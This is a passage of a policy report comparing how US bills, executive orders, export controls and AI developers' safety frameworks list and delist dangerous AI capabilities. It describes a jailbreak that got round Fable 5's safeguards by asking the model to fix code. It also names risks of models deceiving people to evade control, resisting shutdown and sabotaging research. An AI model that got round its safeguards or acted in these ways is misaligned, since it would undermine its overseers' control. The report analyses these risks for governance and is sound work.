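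If the secretary missed the April deadline, the developer could resume, and the secretary would need materially different facts to issue a second provisional order. Delay would therefore help the developer. By contrast, delay at the EPA kept chemicals on the list, and delay by the European Commission keeps models in the systemic-risk class.

At the hearing, the secretary must show the developer the information behind the order and "bear the burden of demonstrating that adequate evidence supports the order". The bill doesn't define "adequate". The secretary, or an officer the secretary chooses, would also run the hearing, so the burden is less demanding than it would be before an independent judge. A federal court could overturn a final order only if the developer persuaded it that the order was unreasonable or unlawful.

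The secretary must withdraw an order once the developer meets the conditions stated in it, or once the activity would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer can apply for withdrawal at any time and must get an answer within 14 days, whereas in the EU the developer of a designated model must wait six months before applying. The secretary may quickly reject a repeat application that presents no new facts.

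If the evidence for an order becomes inconclusive after a month, perhaps because another team fails to repeat a worrying test, the secretary might refuse to withdraw the order because nobody has shown that the danger is gone. But renewing the order after 90 days would require a positive finding, which inconclusive evidence would not support. Expiry therefore protects a developer that can't prove its model safe. The reporting thresholds have no expiry date, which is easier to defend because reporting burdens a company far less than a shutdown does.

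Emergency orders would also be the only way any federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. The administration could not use other powers for that purpose, such as the export controls it placed on Anthropic's models in June 2026. This limit covers only frontier models, so the president might have more freedom to restrict the startup's small model than a much larger one.

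Supporters of the bill have asked for milder powers that officials could use earlier. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent checks on AI, welcomed the licensing of competing evaluators because this would avoid writing a single testing method into law. But Fathom wanted the government to be able to push companies to close gaps in their safeguards before a catastrophe was imminent.

### Anthropic's draft

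In October 2026 Anthropic was circulating its own draft bill in Congress. The Next Web, a technology news site, reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that under the draft the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the FRONTIER Act, the draft would not require evaluators to have a licence.

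The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft allow a model to be blocked for a similar danger, but they differ in who decides. The secretary decides first under the FRONTIER Act, and a court may later review whether the decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the government must convince the court before it can act. If experts were evenly divided about a model, a secretary might be able to defend an order blocking it as reasonable, while a court that had to be persuaded would probably refuse to block it.

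Companies have an interest in the second arrangement, but there is also a principled argument for it. An order could cost a developer enormous sums, and if officials act for political reasons, a judge is a better safeguard than a hearing officer chosen by the secretary. But a court needs time to hear technical evidence, and the model may cause harm in the meantime. Congress could combine the two by letting the secretary block a model for a few days and requiring a court's approval for anything longer.

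Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording on this was not precise enough and that it would rewrite it.

### Federal preemption

Federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, can end a state's reporting duty without anyone showing that the reports are unnecessary. According to Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause is aimed at laws like those of California, New York and Illinois. The clause covers public disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. States could still regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect children and enforce general laws such as those against fraud.

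The clause grew out of a broader proposal. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a discussion draft, released by Obernolte and Trahan in June, that would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing this preemption, warning that technology companies would use it to challenge state laws in court. The bill introduced in July covers fewer subjects, but its preemption does not expire.

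Permanent preemption makes the one-way thresholds more important. The under secretary could raise the compute threshold to 10^27 with one regulation. Developers between 10^26 and 10^27 would then drop out of the federal system, and states could not require them to report incidents.

The industry's main argument is that companies operating nationwide need one set of rules. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, argued at a panel on 1 December that conflicting state requirements are especially costly for small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). The group has estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure depends on the group's own assumptions about how fast businesses would adopt AI (Broadband Breakfast, 2026,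 *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*).

At the same panel, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, who had signed the June letter, said that states can test different approaches and that "three years is a lifetime in AI". Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argued that Congress should match the strongest state protections. This would give companies a fairly uniform standard without weakening those protections, but Congress would have to keep updating it as states respond to new evidence.

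On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", under which state laws more protective than the federal one would remain in force. A state could then cover models trained with 10^25 operations, and the startup in the earlier example would have to report to that state. It would be hard to decide which law is more protective if, for example, a state covered smaller models but gave developers 15 days to report, compared with 72 hours under the FRONTIER Act. Congress could avoid this by comparing each duty separately, so that the state's lower threshold and the shorter federal deadline both applied.

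### Where the bills stand

The House referred the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). News of OpenAI's break-in had emerged days earlier. The Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy calling the bill a "positive step". Crowell & Moring report that the bill had 11 cosponsors from both parties by mid-November. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

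The bill's future now depends largely on Trahan, whose party won majorities in both houses in the November elections. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. That would bring the bill closer to Moran's list, which already includes automated AI research.

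Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) adds that officials could order developers to correct inadequate safeguards, which is close to what Fathom requested. Trahan had not released the full text by late November, so it is unclear whether officials could lower the thresholds.

Moran's bill does not appear to have advanced since June. However, Moran is one of three chairs of a new House AI safety caucus, which Lau and colleagues say has more than two dozen members from both parties and plans to help write AI bills. Any bill that Congress has not passed when the new session begins on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

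## US executive orders and export controls on AI, 2020 to 2026

While Congress debated these bills, presidents and the Commerce Department relied on powers they already had. Four episodes since 2020 show how. The first and last were export controls that required a company to get a licence before sharing the listed item with foreigners. Executive Order 14110 created a reporting duty in 2023, and Executive Order 14409 set up a voluntary scheme in June 2026. Only the voluntary scheme is still in place. The first export control apparently lapsed on a set date, a new president revoked Executive Order 14110, and Commerce withdrew the second export control after negotiating with the company. The government did not publish evidence in any of these three cases that the listed capability was harmless.

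### Software for analysing satellite images

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technical knowledge need a licence for export. Since 2012 it has had a temporary category, 0Y521, for items that its permanent list does not yet cover. In January 2020 it added a piece of AI software to this category under the code 0D521.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covers programs for training a neural network to recognise objects, such as vehicles or houses, in images of the Earth's surface. The rule applied only to programs that let users pick out examples through a graphical interface, reduce differences in scale, colour and rotation, train the network on the examples, and use it to find more objects of the same kind. A program that did all this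 through typed commands instead of a graphical interface would have been exempt, regardless of how well it worked.

Exporters needed a licence for every country except Canada. The control took effect the day the bureau published it, and the public could comment only afterwards.

The listing criterion was easy to meet. Commerce had to determine, with the agreement of the Defense and State Departments, that the software "may provide a significant military or intelligence advantage" to the United States, or that foreign policy reasons justified control. The second ground doesn't depend on what the software can do. The bureau published no test results and named no foreign buyer it was worried about.

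But the category has a sunset, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) explains how renewal works:

- A listing lasts one year.
- The bureau may extend it twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed a shared control to the relevant international group.
- After three years, the bureau can extend it only if its under secretary determines that this is in the country's national security or foreign policy interest.

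If the bureau neither renews the listing nor moves the item to another category, the item falls into EAR99, the class for ordinary goods that companies can usually export without a licence.

The first two renewals therefore require only a pending proposal, not new evidence about the software. The government had submitted a proposal to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls. The group did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic and had too little time for the proposal in 2021, so the bureau renewed the listing in January 2021 and again in January 2022. Export Compliance Daily (2022), a trade publication, reported at the time of the second renewal that the bureau was preparing to make the control permanent.

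The Bureau of Industry and Security does not appear to have extended the software's listing or moved the software to another category. In June 2026 its *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, the official table of these items, still gave 6 January 2023 as the date on which the software would become EAR99. The table showed no move to another category, and its amendment history recorded no later extension. If the bureau did neither, the listing lapsed on 6 January 2023. The table is a poor guide to what is currently controlled, since it also still includes an epoxy whose listing was due to end in 2016.

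The listing ended when renewing it first required an official to make a finding about the national interest. Officials did not have to explain why they didn't renew it. They may have decided that the software no longer mattered, or they may have failed to win other countries' support.

### Executive Order 14110 and its reporting duty

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies about industry's ability to support national defence.

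The order (White House, 2023) defined the models it was meant to cover by their capabilities. A "dual-use foundation model" was a large general-purpose model that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security or public health. The order's three examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting flaws, and evading human control through deception. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition, and the European Commission takes the same position on its own list.

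In practice, however, who had to report depended on a compute threshold. The order required the commerce secretary to set technical conditions for reporting and, until then, required reports on any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, a thousand times lower. The drafters probably chose the lower figure because specialised biological models are much smaller than chatbots, so the main threshold would have missed them.

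The order also covered owners of computing clusters able to perform more than 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days.

The commerce secretary had to update the order's technical conditions "as needed on a regular basis" and, unlike the under secretary in the FRONTIER Act, could have raised or lowered the thresholds. The order set no standard of proof for these changes and gave developers no way to show that a large model was harmless.

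Commerce collected the first reports through a mandatory survey issued in January 2024. That September, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Each quarter, companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations that they had carried out or planned to start within six months. They would then have 30 days to answer the bureau's questions. The bureau left biological models to a separate survey. It estimated that at most 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters.

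The proposed rule was unusually clear about when a company could stop reporting. A company with nothing more to report could stop filing after confirming this for seven quarters in a row. If it sent its last notification of a training run on 15 April 2025, for example, its seventh confirmation would be due on 15 January 2027. It would not need to show that its models were safe or that rivals had overtaken them. It could also keep selling a model above the threshold, provided it did no further training on that scale and acquired no large cluster. In California, by contrast, a company that has trained such a model remains a frontier developer.

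The bureau never finalised the rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws, still described it as a proposal in November 2024. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and the White House (2025) reported the revocation to Congress in March.

The administration gave its reasons for the revocation in three documents. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), which revoked the Biden order, opened with complaints about diversity programmes and border policy. Three days later, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) called for AI "free from ideological bias" and for policies to keep the country in the lead. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President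 Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), came closest to addressing the reporting duty when it described the Biden order's requirements as unnecessarily burdensome and likely to stifle innovation.

None of these reasons concerned capability. The administration did not argue that AI models were unable to help with weapons, or that 10^26 was the wrong threshold. Burden can be a good reason to end a reporting duty, even when the danger is real. But the Bureau of Industry and Security had estimated that its rule would take companies 5,000 hours a year in total. Divided among 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months' work for one employee. The complaint about burden is more convincing for the order as a whole, which dealt with far more than reporting. Companies may also have worried more about handing over secrets than about the hours.

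A president needs no evidence to revoke a predecessor's order, and Biden did not have to meet a set standard of proof when he chose the thresholds. The reporting requirement was as easy to remove as to add, so it lasted only as long as the president supported it. The revocation also ended the special threshold for biological models, and neither California nor New York has a similar one.

### A secret test for "covered frontier models"

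In June 2026 the Trump administration introduced a list of its own. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), or Executive Order 14409, gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government systems, makes the determination after consulting other officials.

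Under the order, a developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order doesn't require anyone to report. It also rules out using the scheme to create a mandatory licence.

Testing capability directly is better than counting operations, because the benchmark can identify a small model that is good at hacking and exclude a large one that isn't. The benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, though, so a model that could help only with biological weapons would not qualify. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, identifies other possible gaps: major developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too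 narrow, and the review may be too short to find the risks.

Secrecy makes a designation hard to contest. The law firm Ropes & Gray points out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the threshold, and that the public will have no chance to comment on the criteria. Suppose a model must solve 60 of 100 hacking tasks to be covered, and it solves 62. If the answers to three of the tasks it solved were online before it was trained, it may have solved only 59 by its own ability. A developer that could see the tasks and the score could point this out, but one told only that its model is covered cannot tell whether the result was close, whether the tasks were sound or what tools the testers gave the model. It can run its own tests, but it cannot show that they measure the same thing.

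Secrecy also makes it harder to argue that a model belongs on the list. An outside researcher may prove that a model finds serious flaws but be unable to tell whether it would pass the NSA's threshold.

The order contains no procedure for removing a designation. A developer could ask the NSA to reconsider if freely available models caught up with its covered model, or if software makers repaired the flaws that model could exploit. The agency would have no deadline and no duty to give reasons. The order also states that it creates no enforceable rights, so a developer might sue only under some other law.

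Keeping parts of the benchmark secret makes sense because developers could train their models to do well or badly on a public test, and attackers could learn which weaknesses the NSA considers important. But the order lets officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so they could still show the tasks to company staff with security clearances. That would help large American companies most. A startup may have nobody with a clearance, and Ropes & Gray notes that a foreign developer may face objections at home if it submits a model to an American intelligence agency.

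The scheme is voluntary, so a wrong designation should do a developer little harm. That became less certain ten days after Trump signed the order, when his commerce secretary used a compulsory power against two of Anthropic's models.

### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was released to a small group of partners who use it to defend computer systems.

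On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model anywhere in the world. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries a Bloomberg report, says that the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

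On 26 June, Lutnick partly relaxed the control on Mythos 5 for some US companies and federal agencies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) gives their number as more than 100. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June.

| | Before Commerce imposed the controls | Before Commerce lifted them |
|---|---|---|
| Technical evidence | A report by Amazon researchers, who had got round Fable 5's safeguards | A new safeguard against that technique, government tests of the safeguards, and Anthropic's tests of rival models |
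| Stated finding | None in the letter | Lutnick's determination on 26 June that safeguards were appropriate for trusted partners |
| Undertakings by Anthropic | None cited | To detect and fix security risks, cooperate on future releases, and report malicious activity |
| Time taken | Three days from the models' release | Eighteen days from the first letter |

### The evidence for imposing the controls

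Government officials have said little about their evidence. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, was asked about a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. According to S&P Global (2026), when members pressed him on whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body elsewhere in the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the decision. The rules for such letters do not require other departments to do so.

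Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same evening, that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. The technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws. Anthropic had seen a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all already known.

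According to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), press reports described something worse, a bypass that gave access to the model's unrestricted ability to find unknown flaws and write working attack code. Anthropic's later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), falls between the two. Anthropic acknowledges that in one case Fable 5 wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, but maintains that the technique exposed no ability unique to the Mythos-level model.

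The company supported this by trying the same tasks on other models. Three less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's much weaker Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 deprived attackers of very little. However, the company was testing its own defence, and the tests covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, not everything the technique might have uncovered.

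Comparing a model with its rivals also has the drawback noted earlier, that each release can help justify the next. But the comparison is a stronger argument against recalling one model while equally capable models stay on sale.

Much of the disagreement concerned the listing criterion. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a new model, because nobody knows how to make safeguards perfect. With Amazon, Microsoft and Google, it has since begun drafting a scale that scores a jailbreak on four points: how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to discover. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, since asking a model to fix code takes little skill. The scale could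 become a criterion for government action, but only once somebody decides how to weigh the four scores and who assigns them.

The strongest argument for Lutnick's decision is the need for speed. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for seeing a risk from foreign military intelligence. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to the public, and if the bypass was as serious as press reports suggested, attackers could have done a lot of damage during a normal rulemaking. That justifies acting on incomplete evidence for a few days, but it doesn't explain why the letter gave no reasons or why the control had no end date, when even the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would expire.

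### What preceded the removal

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. The company says the classifier stops the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. It also says that CAISI tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

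The classifier addresses the specific complaint but does not change the underlying model, and Anthropic expects people to find other jailbreaks, so Commerce cannot have required proof that nobody could get round the safeguards. It also allowed Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to return first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports from the letter of 26 June that the department had evaluated "diversion risks", meaning the chance that the model would reach the wrong hands. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* quotes Lutnick's determination that the safeguards were good enough for certain trusted partners. The main protection for Mythos 5 was therefore the choice of users.

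Evidence about safeguards would not take a model off the EU's list, and it would not have ended the duty to report under Executive Order 14110. Exempting models on such evidence makes more sense for an export control, whose purpose is to keep a product away from particular people. If a legislature allowed the same exemption from a reporting list, the government would stop receiving reports on capable models as soon as their developers had installed good safeguards.

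The undertakings were separate from the evidence, because promises about future conduct do not show what a model can do now. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) relays Reuters' account of the final letter. Lutnick wrote that he was lifting the restrictions because Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. He could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments.

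Something close to a reporting duty thus replaced the licence requirement, but it applies to only one company and is based on a private letter. Anthropic also announced that it would give officials early access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, promptly tell them about serious jailbreaks, and provide computing power for government research. Some of these commitments go further than the voluntary scheme in Executive Order 14409. Outsiders can't tell whether Commerce lifted the controls because the new safeguard had removed the danger or because Anthropic had made these promises.

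*Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, an article in the online law journal *Just Security*, had asked for the missing criterion soon after the first letter. It urged Commerce to publish the nature of the threat, the steps that would resolve it, and the likelihood that other companies' models would be treated the same way. It noted that some people suspected the government of singling out Anthropic, which the Department of War had labelled a supply-chain risk in February. Clear conditions for removal would have made that suspicion easier to test.

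Critics abroad were more concerned about the reversals. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), a commentary from a British think tank, notes that the EU was offered Mythos after weeks of negotiation, then lost access within days. It argues that cutting off allies and foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence everyone relies on. On this view, the control made it harder for outsiders to gather evidence that might have justified keeping or removing it.

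### Pressure to volunteer

The legal basis for the controls remains open to challenge. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself as an item under export control. Commerce had also told companies in three published opinions that using software remotely was not an export. A bill in Congress would give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests it may have lacked that power in June. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive. Members of Congress also raised questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), which Rep. Liccardo's office published on 18 June.

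Even so, the episode has made the voluntary scheme harder to refuse. At the July hearing Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June order. OpenAI had already released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was not quite the best process. A developer that disagrees with a secret designation therefore has to consider the risk of a licence requirement as well as the inconvenience of a 30-day review.

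Representative Gregory Meeks objected at the hearing that officials were increasingly making policy through private letters instead of rules that apply equally to everyone. Kessler said he expected more rules on releases of advanced models, but did not think more regulation meant more national security.

Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could put models above stated technical limits into the temporary 0Y521 category, which it used for the satellite-image software. Every developer could then see what was on the list. The Defense and State Departments would have to agree to the listing, and it would lapse after a year unless Commerce renewed it. The letter to Anthropic required none of this. But a published entry would need a definition that still fit the dangerous models a year later, and Commerce's 2020 definition depended on whether a program had a graphical interface.

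## Capability categories in developers' own safety frameworks

In September 2023, a month before President Biden's executive order, Anthropic became the first AI company to publish a safety framework. In such a framework, a company names the dangerous capabilities it will watch for, the thresholds at which it will act, and the safeguards it will then add. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks, and lawmakers in California, New York and the EU have built on them.

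These private lists now have legal weight. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risk, but lets them set their own thresholds. In the EU, developers can show compliance with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes both arrangements and notes that California can fine a company for violating its own framework. A company can make a violation less likely by raising a threshold, without a change in the law.

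Stelling and colleagues also scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already named, which suggests that new categories depend heavily on someone happening to notice them. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, so a company with good safety practices but a vague document would score poorly.

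### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company last revised in April 2025, has unusually explicit listing criteria. OpenAI treats a capability as a "Tracked Category", which it tests for and prepares safeguards against, if the risk meets all five:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
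- **Severe:** the harm could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could cause the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to repair it.

A capability must meet all five of OpenAI's criteria to be listed, so the criteria tend to leave dangerous capabilities off. If OpenAI had an independent 10% chance of wrongly finding each criterion unmet, it would leave off a capability that meets all five 41% of the time. Under the US chemical law, meeting any one criterion is enough to keep a chemical on the list, so the law tends to keep harmless chemicals listed.

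OpenAI's severity criterion is also much harder to meet than California's definition of catastrophic risk. An attack that killed 500 people would meet California's definition but not OpenAI's.

The fourth criterion favours listing because it compares a category's risk with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI therefore cannot drop a category because rival chatbots now offer the same help. It can, however, keep the category on the list and relax its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. OpenAI would have to announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise.

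The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends changes to the framework. Outsiders have no right to petition, and OpenAI has not set a standard of proof for adding or removing a category. The framework has a second tier, "Research Categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not yet meet all five criteria. OpenAI promises to develop better tests for these capabilities and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible.

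### The removal of persuasion

OpenAI applied the new criteria to its existing categories in the same revision.

| Earlier category | Status since April 2025 | OpenAI's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Tracked | Meets the criteria |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Research | Nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting |
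| Model autonomy: self-improvement | Tracked | A distinct, net new and potentially irremediable risk |
| Model autonomy: acting alone for long periods, and replicating | Research | The accounts of how harm would occur are not mature enough |
| Persuasion | Neither | Does not fit the criteria, which require severe harm |

OpenAI did not say which criterion persuasion failed, but its explanation suggests it was severity. It wrote that the framework focuses on risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Persuasion might also fail the fifth criterion, because propaganda usually works slowly and others can answer it.

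The company published no test results to support the removal and no estimate of how much harm a very persuasive model could do. It said it deals with the problem in other ways, by banning the use of its products to manipulate political views, investigating influence operations, and supporting state laws on labelling the origin of AI content. It also argued that many of the problems need a society-wide response. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company would rely on its terms of service and monitoring for misuse.

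These may be good reasons to think that testing before release is the wrong remedy. A model's effect on an election depends on who uses it, how many messages they send and whether anyone believes them, which a laboratory test can't easily capture. But these reasons have little bearing on whether the capability could cause severe harm, which is OpenAI's own criterion.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion as a Research Category. He accepted that society has to deal with much of the problem but denied that this excused the company. He also pointed to OpenAI's original threshold for "critical" persuasion, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Such a model could talk employees into handing over passwords or officials into abusing their powers, so it seems capable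 of causing severe harm.

Mowshowitz's argument is more convincing. OpenAI's reasoning holds for a model that writes slightly better campaign leaflets, but thresholds exist to deal with models that nobody has built yet. OpenAI followed the same principle when it kept replication as a Research Category before it had a mature account of the danger. Mowshowitz also complained more broadly that the framework covers only threats that somebody has already named and can measure. The Research Categories partly answer that complaint and retain a little of what OpenAI removed. The category for acting alone over long periods includes "successful social engineering attacks", in which a model tricks people as part of a larger operation, but no Research Category covers mass political manipulation.

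### Google DeepMind's addition of manipulation

In September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. The new threshold concerns models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, causing harm on a severe scale. Winsome Marketing's *New AI Safety Framework Addresses Manipulation and Misalignment*, which mistakenly credits the update to OpenAI, reports that the revision also expanded the protocols for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down.

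The two companies disagreed mainly about how much evidence a listing needs. Earlier that year, a team mostly at Google DeepMind had described an "evidence dilemma" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). Developers have to prepare for severe risks before there is clear evidence of the capabilities behind them, so the team favoured anticipating risks "even before they start to appear likely", though it put off the most speculative ones, such as new dangers from superintelligence. This approach allows a developer to list manipulation while the tests are still crude, whereas OpenAI's second criterion requires a usable test first.

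G42, a technology group based in Abu Dhabi, gives near misses, expert advice and industry standards as grounds for adding capabilities. A near miss is a good reason to add a capability, but a year without near misses or months without serious incidents is a weak reason to remove one. Relying on industry standards also has a drawback, because a company that follows them has less reason to add a category if several leading companies drop it.

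### Later changes at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was still applying its April 2025 framework in September 2026, and the framework still did not include persuasion. The company had written in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework to fit more capable models, but it announced no new categories.

The same announcement shows how much can depend on whether a company tracks a capability. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that its Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the higher of the framework's two levels. It then required its strictest security for work involving Astra and began monitoring every use of the model with tools. It also paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. *Path to Astra* confirmed the designation in September.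 A comparable result for persuasion would not have triggered anything under the framework, which no longer has a threshold for persuasion.

Anthropic has changed its list more often. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July includes a changelog going back to 2023. In October 2024 the company changed its threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running) so that reaching it would prompt further tests instead of automatically triggering stricter safeguards. Anthropic explained that it had set the original threshold while it was still learning about the threats, and had since concluded that the capability, at that level, did not need the stricter safeguards. Unlike most of what OpenAI wrote about persuasion, this explanation addresses how dangerous the capability is, though the changelog gives no test results.

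In the same update, Anthropic added a threshold for models that can significantly advance AI research. In March 2025 it split this threshold into a lower level, for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, and a higher one, for dramatically speeding up progress. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but acknowledged that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder. Two weeks later it published a complete rewrite of the policy.

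Anthropic's current policy has no threshold for entry-level research. Its threshold for automated research requires either that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated. The main concern behind the earlier entry-level threshold was that a misaligned model might sabotage the company's work, and a separate threshold now covers that risk. But the current policy also states that earlier or more easily measured thresholds might be sensible.

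Anthropic has adjusted the acceleration test twice since the rewrite. To meet it, AI capabilities must advance at double the normal rate, at least partly because of automation. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which more computing power and better algorithms together produce a ninefold gain. Doubling that rate would mean a gain of about 81-fold, or two years' progress in one. If progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI tools, and the tools brought it back up to ninefold, they would have doubled the rate. But it has been clear since July that this would not count, because overall progress would not have sped up. Anthropic argues that a steady trend gives less reason to expect runaway improvement. That is reasonable, but a developer that keeps adjusting a definition can change what a category covers without changing its name.

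Anthropic also changed its weapons thresholds. The one it added in March 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, whereas the two in its July 2026 policy cover only chemical and biological weapons. GovAI defended the rewrite in more general terms. It thought admitting constraints was better than retaining promises the company would not fulfil, but said the result depended on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

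### California's duty to justify changes

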